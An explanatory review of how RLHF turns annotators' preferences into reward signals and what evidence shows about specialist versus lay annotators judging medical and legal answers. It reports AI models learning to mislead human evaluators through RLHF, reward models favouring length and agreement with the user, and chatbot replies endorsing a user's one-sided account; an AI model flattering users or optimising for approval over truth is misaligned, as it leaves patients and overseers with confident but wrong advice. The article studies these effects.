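# Specialist and generalist annotators in training AI for radiology, medicine and law: accuracy and confident error

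## How human judgements train a model, and who gives them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial intelligence model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after the model has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The ratings come from annotators, people who label data or judge a model's answers, usually for pay. Almost anyone can judge an answer about how to plan a birthday party, but most people cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one when the question is whether a brain scan shows bleeding or how long a tenant has to contest an eviction. Companies and hospitals that build models for medicine and law therefore have to choose whose judgement to train on. The concern is that a model rewarded by people who miss its errors will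 keep making those errors, and in a confident tone.

### The steps of RLHF

After the word-prediction stage, a model can only continue a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments about treaties and calendars. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences and stops.

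The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors began by writing good answers to prompts themselves, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. Four steps then turned the contractors' opinions into training:

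1. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine for each ranking.
2. A contractor ranked the answers from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two answers to one question, with a record of which one the annotator preferred. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, and the team gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
3. The team fitted a reward model to the pairs. This is a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and its training widens the gap between the numbers for preferred and rejected answers.
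4. The team trained the first model against the reward model. The first model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because a model that chases the score too hard can end up with answers that score well for bad reasons.

In the final round of training, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, so whatever the contractors had tended to favour or overlook in their rankings could now affect every answer's score.

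### From choices to scores

The reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score, *r*, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance that A wins depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

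Suppose the model has written two answers to a question about a drug dose, one right and plainly worded, the other wrong but better written. If 95 of 100 specialists pick the right answer, the best-fitting scores put it 2.9 ahead. If 100 people with no medical training cannot tell which is right and choose at random, the gap is zero, and the reward favours neither dose. If 70 of them choose the wrong answer because it is better written, that answer leads by 0.85, and further training pushes the model towards it. A shared bias among annotators can therefore reverse the training signal, which random mistakes only weaken.

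It matters a good deal whether non-specialists' errors are random or systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, which would be reassuring if it held in medicine and law. In the same book, Lambert also warns of common biases in such data towards longer answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user, which have little to do with whether, for example, a dose is correct.

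The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer is often only the best of those offered, all of which may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that the source of the preferences determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If annotators never notice that an answer has confused two drugs with similar names, the reward model can't learn to recognise that error from their choices.

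A reasonable argument for using non-specialists is that people generally find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data works so well. It is plainly true of poems but less obviously true of drug doses, where someone who could not have written the answer may also be unable to check it.

### Two variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model that drafts clinic notes from conversations between doctors and patients, with physicians choosing between drafts.

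Rubric-based rewards replace the comparison with a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading answers. A language model judges each answer against the list, and the score becomes the reward. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions for writing rubrics for science questions, under which each rubric must have 7 to 20 weighted criteria, worded so that a non-expert can apply them without looking anything up.

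Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics a program can often check the final answer, and language models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert still describes human data as essential at the limits of what models can do and for establishing the right answer. Few medical or legal questions can be checked automatically, so the choice of annotator still matters in those fields.

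### Labels, preferences and rubrics

Discussions of "expert data" often conflate three things that people provide. A label is a statement about a piece of data, such as "this scan shows a bleed". A preference ranks one answer above another without implying that either is correct. A rubric sets out in advance what a good answer must contain.

The best-known labels in brain imaging come from the 2019 Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) challenge, which Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues describe in *Construction of a Machine Learning Dataset through Collaboration*. Neuroradiologists, who specialise in imaging the brain and spine, marked whether each CT image showed each of five types of bleeding, according to *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability*, a study that trained a detector on the data. Such a detector learns to reproduce the marks. A wrong mark gives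 the detector a wrong answer for one image, which a second reader can correct by looking at the same image.

Preferences are harder to audit because the record usually includes the annotator's choice of A over B but not the reason for it. The annotator may have spotted a fabricated precedent in B or simply liked A's headings, and the reward model receives the same pair in both cases.

Most of the radiology evidence on annotator expertise concerns labels, while RLHF uses preferences. If a bleed detector did worse when trained on labels from junior doctors than on labels from neuroradiologists, that would show that a model can learn its annotators' mistakes. It would leave open whether a model also learns them when it is trained through comparisons and a reward model, and whether it then states them confidently.

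### Who the annotators are

Annotators range from lay raters, who have no professional training in medicine or law, to subspecialists. Between them, in order of increasing expertise, are students of medicine or law, trainees such as residents (qualified doctors still learning a specialty), and fully qualified doctors and lawyers working outside their own field. Most crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online, are lay raters, though a crowdworking platform can also recruit nurses or paralegals.

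A specialist annotator is qualified and practising in the exact field of the task, and everyone else is a generalist annotator. For a brain scan, a neuroradiologist is a specialist but a cardiologist is a generalist. Generalists range from crowdworkers to far better informed people, such as a tax lawyer grading answers about evictions.

Real projects use annotators from across this range. Ouyang and colleagues were building a general assistant, so they screened contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs. They did not set out to select for subject knowledge. The RSNA labels came from 60 members of the American Society of Neuroradiology, according to *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*. Other imaging teams combine people with different levels of expertise. For *Label-efficient deep semantic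 segmentation of intracranial hemorrhages in CT-scans*, a fifth-year radiology resident and a neuroradiologist with over 15 years' experience labelled 51 scans together. For *Deep learning-based segmentation of brain parenchyma and ventricular system in CT scans*, radiographers, who operate the scanners, traced the brain structures by hand and a radiologist verified their work.

The word "expert" is used just as loosely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited what they call expert subjects to check answers about long reading passages. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. That is a sensible panel for reading comprehension, but "expert" in this sense does not carry over to radiology. "Non-expert" can mean a crowdworker in one study, a medical student in another and an experienced doctor from a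 neighbouring field in a third, so results from the three cannot be combined into a single finding about "non-experts". Who counts as qualified also depends on what designers want annotators' judgements for, as Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Agreement between annotators is a poor substitute for knowing who they are. When they agree, they may all be right, or they may all be making the same mistake. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test, agreed about 77% of the time.

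### Confident error and calibration

A confident error is a wrong answer given without signs of doubt or with high stated confidence. Calibration measures how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are correct.

Suppose two models each answer 100 medical questions and get 70 right. The first gives 90% confidence for every answer, so it makes 30 confident errors. The second gives 90% confidence for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, and it makes only 6 confident errors. Its other 24 errors are marked with 40% confidence, so a doctor has reason to check them.

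Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether non-specialist judgements do harm. Chatbots seldom attach percentages to their answers, and readers infer confidence from tone, such as whether an answer hedges, mentions an alternative diagnosis or recommends a further test. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, but rejects the view that training after the word-prediction stage is merely cosmetic. If annotators prefer confident prose, RLHF could make a model sound more confident without changing its accuracy.

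### What is true, what a reviewer approves and what the reward model predicts

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people often conflate when they call an answer "good". The first is whether the answer is correct. To score this, researchers need a reference standard, an answer they treat as correct, which usually comes from several experts working without a time limit. The second is whether a human reviewer, typically one person in a hurry, approves of the answer. The third is the reward model's score, an automatic substitute for that reviewer's approval.

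An approved answer can still be wrong, because reviewers sometimes miss errors. A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept as right. A reviewer who sees 40 wrong answers and passes 10 has a false positive rate of 25%. Specialists should have a lower rate than lay raters, but how much lower has to be measured, and specialists can also approve wrong answers.

Predicted reward can also differ from approval because the reward model copies annotators' judgements imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it had trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. Hiring specialists does not by itself fix this. A hospital could pay neuroradiologists for every comparison and still get a reward model that favours answers similar in length to the ones they preferred.

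The case against non-specialist annotators depends on three claims all being true. The first is that people without specialist training miss errors that specialists would catch. The second is that these misses affect the reward, which will not happen if the mistakes are random and cancel out over thousands of pairs. The third is that training against that reward amplifies the misses, leaving a model that is wrong more often than before, or wrong with less sign of doubt. The direct test would be to train one clinical or legal model twice by RLHF, once on specialists' judgements and once on non-specialists', and compare the results. No known study has done this, so the evidence for each claim comes from separate experiments, often with different annotators and different kinds of model.

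## What reviewers without specialist training miss in medical answers

People without specialist training can be expected to miss errors in medical answers. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) points out that invented medical facts tend to be written in technical terms and accompanied by reasoning that seems coherent. In one test, ChatGPT described the drug tazobactam as a sedative. A reader could not tell from the description that this was wrong without already knowing that hospitals give tazobactam with an antibiotic to stop bacteria from breaking the antibiotic down.

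### Choosing the better answer and finding its errors

The tazobactam error comes from *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), a German study of drug advice. It used 70 consecutive questions that health professionals, nearly all of them doctors, had sent to Hannover Medical School's drug information centre between June and October 2023. The centre's staff had answered each one, with a senior physician's approval. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and showed both answers to three raters, unlabelled and in random order.

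The raters were a first-year resident in internal medicine and clinical toxicology, a fourth-year resident in internal medicine, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23 years' experience. Only the pharmacologist counts as a specialist annotator for this task.

| | First-year resident | Fourth-year resident | Clinical pharmacologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 69 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
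| Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 32 (45.7%) | 23 (32.9%) | 39 (55.7%) |
| Found a factual error in the physicians' answer | 4 (5.7%) | 5 (7.1%) | 12 (17.1%) |

The pharmacologist and the two residents agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, with an alpha of 0.943 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). On whether an answer contained a factual error, alpha was only 0.486, which the study classes as insufficient. The pharmacologist flagged 39 chatbot answers and the fourth-year resident flagged 23, so that resident left at least 16 of the pharmacologist's 39 unflagged. The first-year resident left at least 7 unflagged. If the pharmacologist was right every time, the fourth-year resident missed at least 41% of the answers with errors and the first-year resident at least 18%.

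A rater needs only one reason to reject the worse of two answers. If an answer contains three errors, a rater who spots all three, a rater who spots one, and a rater who spots none but finds the answer long-winded will all choose the other answer.

In Hannover, a doctor in the first year of practice produced almost the same 70 preferences as a senior pharmacologist, but this may not mean that a company can save money by using less experienced doctors to rank answers. The Hannover pairs were very unequal. All three raters gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's answers a median of 2. The chatbot's answers were also more than twice as long, and the raters correctly identified them as AI-written in at least 69 of 70 cases, so they may have chosen the physicians' answers partly because they recognised them. In RLHF, both answers usually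 come from the same model. If they differ only in whether they mention a drug interaction, a rater who misses the interaction has little besides style to judge by.

The study cannot show how the ability to spot errors grows with experience, because it had only one rater at each level. The fourth-year resident flagged fewer chatbot errors than the first-year, but that may be because one rater was lenient. The raters also wrote the paper, and they sometimes counted an omission as an error. GPT-3.5 is long out of date. It called Actrapid, a brand of insulin, a painkiller, and current models are much less likely to make that mistake. The gap between ranking answers and checking them is less likely to change with newer models, since it depends on how people compare things.

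### What patients and the public accept

Researchers studying lay raters have mostly asked them about things other than errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, where the public can consult registered doctors, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 adults recruited online each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the HealthTap doctors' answers.

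The 87% probably overstates the rate of false positives. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", and the physicians knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians graded the answers without knowing the source, they rated the AI's and the doctors' about equally. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may explain some of the 81%. Still, lay acceptance differed by only eight percentage points between two groups of answers that physicians had rated differently for accuracy.

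In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Although they were judging authorship, the result suggests that an annotation company should not rely on lay raters' confidence to decide which of their judgements to discard.

Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, compared patients with specialists more directly. They took 100 questions from a German medical forum and collected answers from the forum's doctors and, in August 2023, from GPT-4. Sixty-four patients rated the answers for empathy and usefulness. Fifteen specialists, three in each of five fields, also rated correctness and flagged potentially harmful advice. Sixteen of the 100 GPT-4 answers were flagged by at least one specialist.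 Specialists gave the flagged answers a mean of 3.84 out of 5 for correctness, against 4.62 for the rest, and rated them lower for usefulness too, but patients rated them as highly as the others.

That result is weaker than it first appears. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one specialist in three saw a potential harm, so most specialists did not flag them either. The same specialists both flagged and scored the answers, so part of the drop is built into the comparison. The team also never asked patients whether an answer was correct. Even so, some of the problems were plainly too specialized for patients to spot. Spotting one of them required knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

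Many patients with a chronic illness read about it for years, but they may still judge the accuracy of medical answers less well than specialists do. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialists in inflammatory bowel disease and three patients with the disease rated the accuracy of GPT-3.5's and doctors' answers to 263 questions. The specialists found the doctors' answers more accurate. The six raters' combined averages were almost identical, at 4.11 for the doctors and 4.12 for ChatGPT, so the patients must have rated ChatGPT's answers slightly higher. This is only weak evidence, because each group had three people and the specialists' result had a *P* value of .02 in a study that ran many such tests.

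Studies often have clinicians judge correctness and patients judge helpfulness, as Armbruster and colleagues did. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients often liked the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians did the accuracy and safety checks it describes. Such studies show that patients like some wrong answers, but not whether the same patients would find the errors if asked to look.

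### Asking people to look for errors

In *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write plausible but wrong answers to health questions and mixed them roughly three to one with sound answers. They gave 500 answers to raters recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each batch of 50 answers went to three raters with a degree in health or medicine and three with no medical background. The raters with degrees are generalists in the sense used here, because the questions ranged across medicine and the team did not match raters to topics.

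The questions came from three collections. HealthQA has short questions written by medical experts, MedicationQA has consumers' questions about drugs, and LiveQA has longer questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The last two columns below give approximate false positive rates, calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures and the share of wrong answers in each collection.

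| Collection | Accuracy, health degree | Accuracy, lay | Wrong answers accepted, health degree | Wrong answers accepted, lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 81% | 67% | 22% | 41% |
| MedicationQA | 73% | 58% | 27% | 45% |
| LiveQA | 59% | 51% | 40% | 53% |

Lay raters did worse than raters with health degrees on every collection, even though they knew they were looking for errors. This partly answers the objection that earlier participants were only asked about trust. On LiveQA, lay raters did about as well as chance, and raters with health degrees did not do much better.

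The size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-3.5 wrote the errors on request, and mistakes a model makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot. Raters with health degrees reported checking answers against medical reference sites, so some of their advantage may have come from looking things up. Elsewhere, the paper reports that medically qualified raters agreed with the intended labels at a kappa of 0.83, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 59% to 81%.

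Lay judgement looked better in a more recent survey. In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and fever in a child (*But it sounded confident*, 2026). The advice was inaccurate in five of them. Participants rated how far they agreed that each piece of advice was accurate. Between 62% and 87% agreed when the advice was accurate, compared with between 11% and 36% when it was inaccurate. Trust was also about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate.

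Part of the reason may be that some of the errors were obvious. The inaccurate heartburn advice was to ignore it because heartburn is "never dangerous", and only 11% of participants accepted that. The inaccurate headache advice attributed headaches to eye strain or dehydration, which is much easier to believe, and 36% accepted it. Participants also saw three conversations about each complaint, so they could notice when one contradicted the others. This is a little like ranking several answers to the same prompt, which may be easier than judging one answer alone.

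The survey also varied tone and disclaimers, with little effect. When participants rated how confident the advice sounded, accurate advice scored about 5.4 out of 7 in the confident tone and 5.3 in the tentative one. Inaccurate advice scored about 4 in both. Participants seem to have rated advice as more confident when they believed it, although in other experiments crowdworkers have found fewer errors in assertively worded text. The survey did not include a check that the two tones really differed, and "probably just eye strain" is not very tentative reassurance. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

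The study was not a controlled experiment, because it did not randomise the order of the conversations or test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer. No clinician reviewed the researchers' judgements about which advice was accurate. People who felt confident about understanding health information did not differ significantly from others in how much they trusted the advice, so screening annotators by self-rated health knowledge may do little good.

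### Emotional support, where people agree on what sounds good

Lay and professional ratings sometimes coincide. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers that therapists, ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama had written to mental health questions from a public forum. Both groups rated the models' answers higher than the human-written ones for clarity, support and respect. The therapists also found the models' answers more professionally acceptable. On this evidence, a company that wanted a kinder chatbot would not need therapists to rate its answers.

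But the team had removed any harmful answers beforehand, so there was little that the therapists would catch and the public would miss. As in Hannover, agreement on the better answer is weak evidence that two groups would find the same faults.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines the fault of endorsement, in which a model's reply adopts the person's own version of events. A reply might tell someone that their sister "clearly doesn't respect" them, for example, based on only one side of the story. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, once with no special instruction, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Compared with the default replies, the friend replies endorsed more and the therapist replies endorsed less.

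Two clinically trained annotators coded a sample of replies. Ninety-four lay raters then judged replies with a simplified version of the same rubric, which described each behaviour to look for. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that both trained annotators marked. When both trained annotators marked endorsement as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time, so the lay raters' errors were mostly missed endorsements. They also rated the friend and therapist replies as about equally helpful. A reward based on those helpfulness ratings would have done almost nothing to train the model to avoid endorsement.

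Lay raters therefore missed a good deal even with a rubric and a current model. How much they missed is uncertain because the reference standard is unreliable, with the two trained annotators agreeing on endorsement at a kappa of only 0.40. The sample is also small. With 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Endorsement is also sometimes correct, since some people really have been badly treated.

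### Newer models and smaller differences

Most of the older studies used models that made crude errors. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three much stronger models from 2025 on 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay raters judged the same 90 replies without knowing which model had written them. The physicians were mostly residents in fields such as general practice and dermatology, so they were generalists for many of the questions. All scores are out of 5.

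| Model | Medical accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

Physicians rated the best model about half a point higher than the worst on accuracy. Lay reviewers ranked the models in the same order on trust, but with a gap of only 0.15. The order was reversed in the ratings for ease of understanding. Rewarding trustworthiness in training would therefore favour accuracy only weakly, and rewarding ease of understanding would favour the model that physicians rated least accurate.

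The pattern was less consistent for individual replies. Lay readers tended to trust Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them as more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but this was hardly true of Claude's (0.12) or ChatGPT's (0.03). The ChatGPT replies that physicians rated as more accurate were harder for lay readers to understand. Each correlation is based on 30 replies, and raters within each group agreed only moderately, which would weaken any relationship between the two groups' scores.

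The physicians also reported no outright fabrications in ChatGPT's or Gemini's replies and almost none in Claude's. Instead, they noticed missing information and misjudged urgency. A lay reader may find these problems especially hard to see, because an incomplete reply can be true and pleasantly short.

### From study participants to paid annotators

These studies don't directly show what a professional annotation team would miss. Unlike patients in a waiting room, annotators may have guidelines, training, a particular reason to check claims and time to look things up. But Agarwal et al. and Chi et al. recruited their lay raters from Prolific, whose paid online workers are much like those who label data, and told them what to look for. The raters still missed many of the faults. None of the studies gave lay raters practice with feedback or a fixed amount of time to search medical references,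 so it is not known how much of the gap these measures would close.

The evidence also covers lay raters far more than doctors working outside their field. The closest comparison for a hospital choosing between general physicians and specialists is the one in Hannover, which involved only two residents and one pharmacologist.

A rough calculation shows how missed errors of this size could affect the comparisons used to train a reward model. Suppose a rater sees one sound answer and one wrong one, judges each as accurately as the *MedHalu* raters did, and picks at random when both seem right or both seem wrong. The chance of choosing the sound answer is then the average of the share of wrong answers the rater catches and the share of sound answers the rater accepts. On HealthQA, lay raters would choose the sound answer 75% of the time and raters with health degrees 84%. On MedicationQA, the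 figures would be 61% and 73%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sound answer on HealthQA would score 1.1 higher than the alternative based on lay raters' choices, and 1.7 higher based on the other raters' choices. On MedicationQA, it would score 0.4 higher based on lay raters' choices and 1.0 higher based on the others'. The signal from lay raters would thus be considerably weaker but still favour the sound answer, and a developer could reduce the noise by collecting more of their judgements.

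That holds only on average, since an error that most raters believe would still reverse the signal. No inaccurate advice in Denecke and Gabarron's survey convinced a majority. The headache advice came closest, with 36% accepting it as accurate and 42% rejecting it. Errors that match folk beliefs are more likely to convince most raters. One wrong answer in *MedHalu* attributed pneumonia to breathing cold air and eating too much dairy. Raters who grew up hearing that cold air causes pneumonia might prefer this answer to a correct one about infection.

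## Specialists and crowdworkers judging the same pairs of answers

To test whether expertise changes preference labels, researchers need specialists and crowdworkers to judge the same pairs of answers. Few public datasets allow this. Developers usually reduce several annotators' judgements to a majority vote before training and, as *REALM* (2026) points out, discard the record of who gave which judgement. The main exception is MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two people screened for expertise judged each pair. They could prefer one answer clearly or slightly, or call a tie.

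### Who counted as an expert

Miranda and colleagues built MultiPref for research on which comparisons to send to people and which to a language model, and recruited its annotators through Prolific. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions only that the screening asked about education, such as whether someone had a bachelor's or graduate degree. The two papers also give different numbers of annotators, 227 and 189.

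Under either description, someone with a master's degree in public health could count as an expert on health questions without having treated a patient. A specialist annotator also has to practise in the exact field, and a degree doesn't show that someone does. Many of MultiPref's experts were probably well-informed generalists.

Most of the questions weren't specialized either. Zhang and colleagues' examples include a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". MultiPref is therefore better evidence about hiring educated annotators for a general assistant than about hiring neuroradiologists or eviction lawyers.

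### How often the two groups disagreed

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups' labels. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison, so neither group had a majority when its members disagreed, and the experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. The main result therefore comes from the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts had judged some of the same pairs of answers.

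| Dataset | Groups | Comparisons with both groups unanimous | Different label | Opposite winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Benchmark authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

In MultiPref, specialists and crowdworkers picked opposite winners in about 265 of the 2,885 comparisons, or about 9%. In another 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

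Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because people tend to be unanimous about easier comparisons. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how split groups are handled. The lower figure comes from treating every split group as a tie, which leaves the same 265 or so reversals but divides them by the whole dataset. The higher figure comes from counting a split group as choosing answer A if either member did, and that rule may account for much of it.

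None of this shows that expertise caused the differences. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, has an 80% chance of preferring answer A and a 20% chance of preferring answer B. If two pairs of these annotators judge the same answers, and each pair is unanimous, the pairs will still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. One check would be to shuffle MultiPref's four annotators into random pairs and test whether experts and crowdworkers differ more than random pairs do, but Jha does not report one. The MT-Bench result is another reason for caution, because its reversal rate is almost the same even though neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers.

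Many of the disagreements were also about taste rather than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues noted the causes of disagreement in a sample of MultiPref comparisons, sometimes listing more than one for the same pair. The length of the answers played a part in 38%, formatting in 20% and an unclear question in 20%. Errors, including invented facts, played a part in only 14%. Errors might cause far more of the disagreement over questions about drug doses, but nobody has published an equivalent analysis of such questions.

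MultiPref has no reference standard, so when the groups picked opposite winners, there is no way to tell which was right. Treating the experts' choice as correct would assume that experts judge more accurately, which is the question at issue. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that even practising clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety.

In Hannover, the residents and the pharmacologist nearly always preferred the same answer, perhaps because the chatbot's answers were so much worse. Jha looked for a similar effect in MultiPref and found that the groups disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. But the best and worst of the six models were only about 20 percentage points apart in win rate, and a better model can still write the worse answer in a given pair.

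### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models twice, once by the experts' labels and once by the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical.

This can happen because a ranking depends on totals. Suppose experts compare 1,000 pairs of answers from models X and Y and prefer X's answer in 550. Crowdworkers reverse 92 of the experts' choices, 50 for X and 42 for Y. X still leads with 542 wins, and its win rate has fallen by less than a percentage point, although nearly a tenth of the labels have changed.

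The real shifts were somewhat larger. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models in the ranking were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of changing places. When he resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples.

The rankings were therefore identical partly by luck and largely because there were only six models. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, Jha calculates an 86% chance that changing the annotators would change the rank of at least one, and with twenty it is almost certain. The calculation assumes that each model's shift is independent of the others', which he could check only against the six. Still, a hospital comparing a few very different models would probably get the same ranking from either group, but the two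 groups would rank fifty closely matched models on a public leaderboard differently.

Physicians' rankings can be stable too. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, physicians with different amounts of experience all tended to rank answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI above answers written by physicians. But they ranked only three sources, so the order had little room to change, and they may still have disagreed about many individual answers.

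### What a reward model would learn from each group

A reward model learns from individual comparisons rather than totals, so the effect of reversed labels depends on whether they share a pattern the model can learn.

If 90% of experts prefer answer A to answer B, A scores 2.2 higher than B under the Bradley–Terry formula. Flipping 9.2% of the choices at random would only reduce that gap to 1.6. If the flips instead happen mostly when B is longer, the reward model can learn to favor longer answers. This might not show up in the ranking of the six models, because each model writes both long and short answers.

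Jha warns that any use of individual labels is unsafe, however many there are. That seems too strong for reward models, which average over many similar pairs and can tolerate a good deal of random error. He presents the effect on reward models as a conjecture and did not train one.

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models on MultiPref without separating specialists from crowdworkers, one on majority votes and the other on every individual label. Both models scored the preferred answer higher by about as much when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. Such a model can therefore strongly favour one answer even if half the annotators preferred the other. A third model, trained to predict how widely opinions would vary, was better at identifying contested pairs. It scored 0.615, against 0.458 for the standard model trained on majority votes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and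 1 is perfect.

Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four annotators as a sign of how strong a preference was. Their reward model scored 3 percentage points higher than a standard one on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. This suggests developers lose useful information when they record only which answer won, whoever the annotators are.

No known study has trained one reward model on MultiPref's expert labels and another on its crowd labels. The dataset keeps each annotator's judgements, so researchers could do this without hiring new annotators. To tell which model was better, they would need to test both on pairs where the right answer is known. Even then, the result would mostly concern everyday questions.

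### The same comparison among eye doctors

*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) used clinical questions about eye care, but all its raters were doctors in the field. Five ophthalmologists wrote 100 cases, each with a reference answer, and AMIE, a medical system based on Google's Gemini, answered the same cases. One resident, one fellow (a doctor training in a subspecialty) and one consultant then compared the two answers to each case without knowing which was AMIE's, and their preferences varied by grade.

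The consultants' preferences were not necessarily the most trustworthy, since the residents were the most accurate diagnosticians of the three groups. Before seeing AMIE's answers, residents put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for consultants and 78% for fellows. Each grade had only three doctors, so one person's taste could account for much of the variation. Still, a company training on these preferences would have got different data for the same pairs depending on which grade it hired.

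### Whether LLM judges side with lay people or specialists

Many developers now save money by using an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a legal dataset whose preference pairs come from one such judge. Three other language models assessed the same 2,400 answers, and only 1.2% of the pairs reversed direction when rebuilt from their verdicts. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but all four models could share a preference for answers that sound good to people who aren't lawyers.

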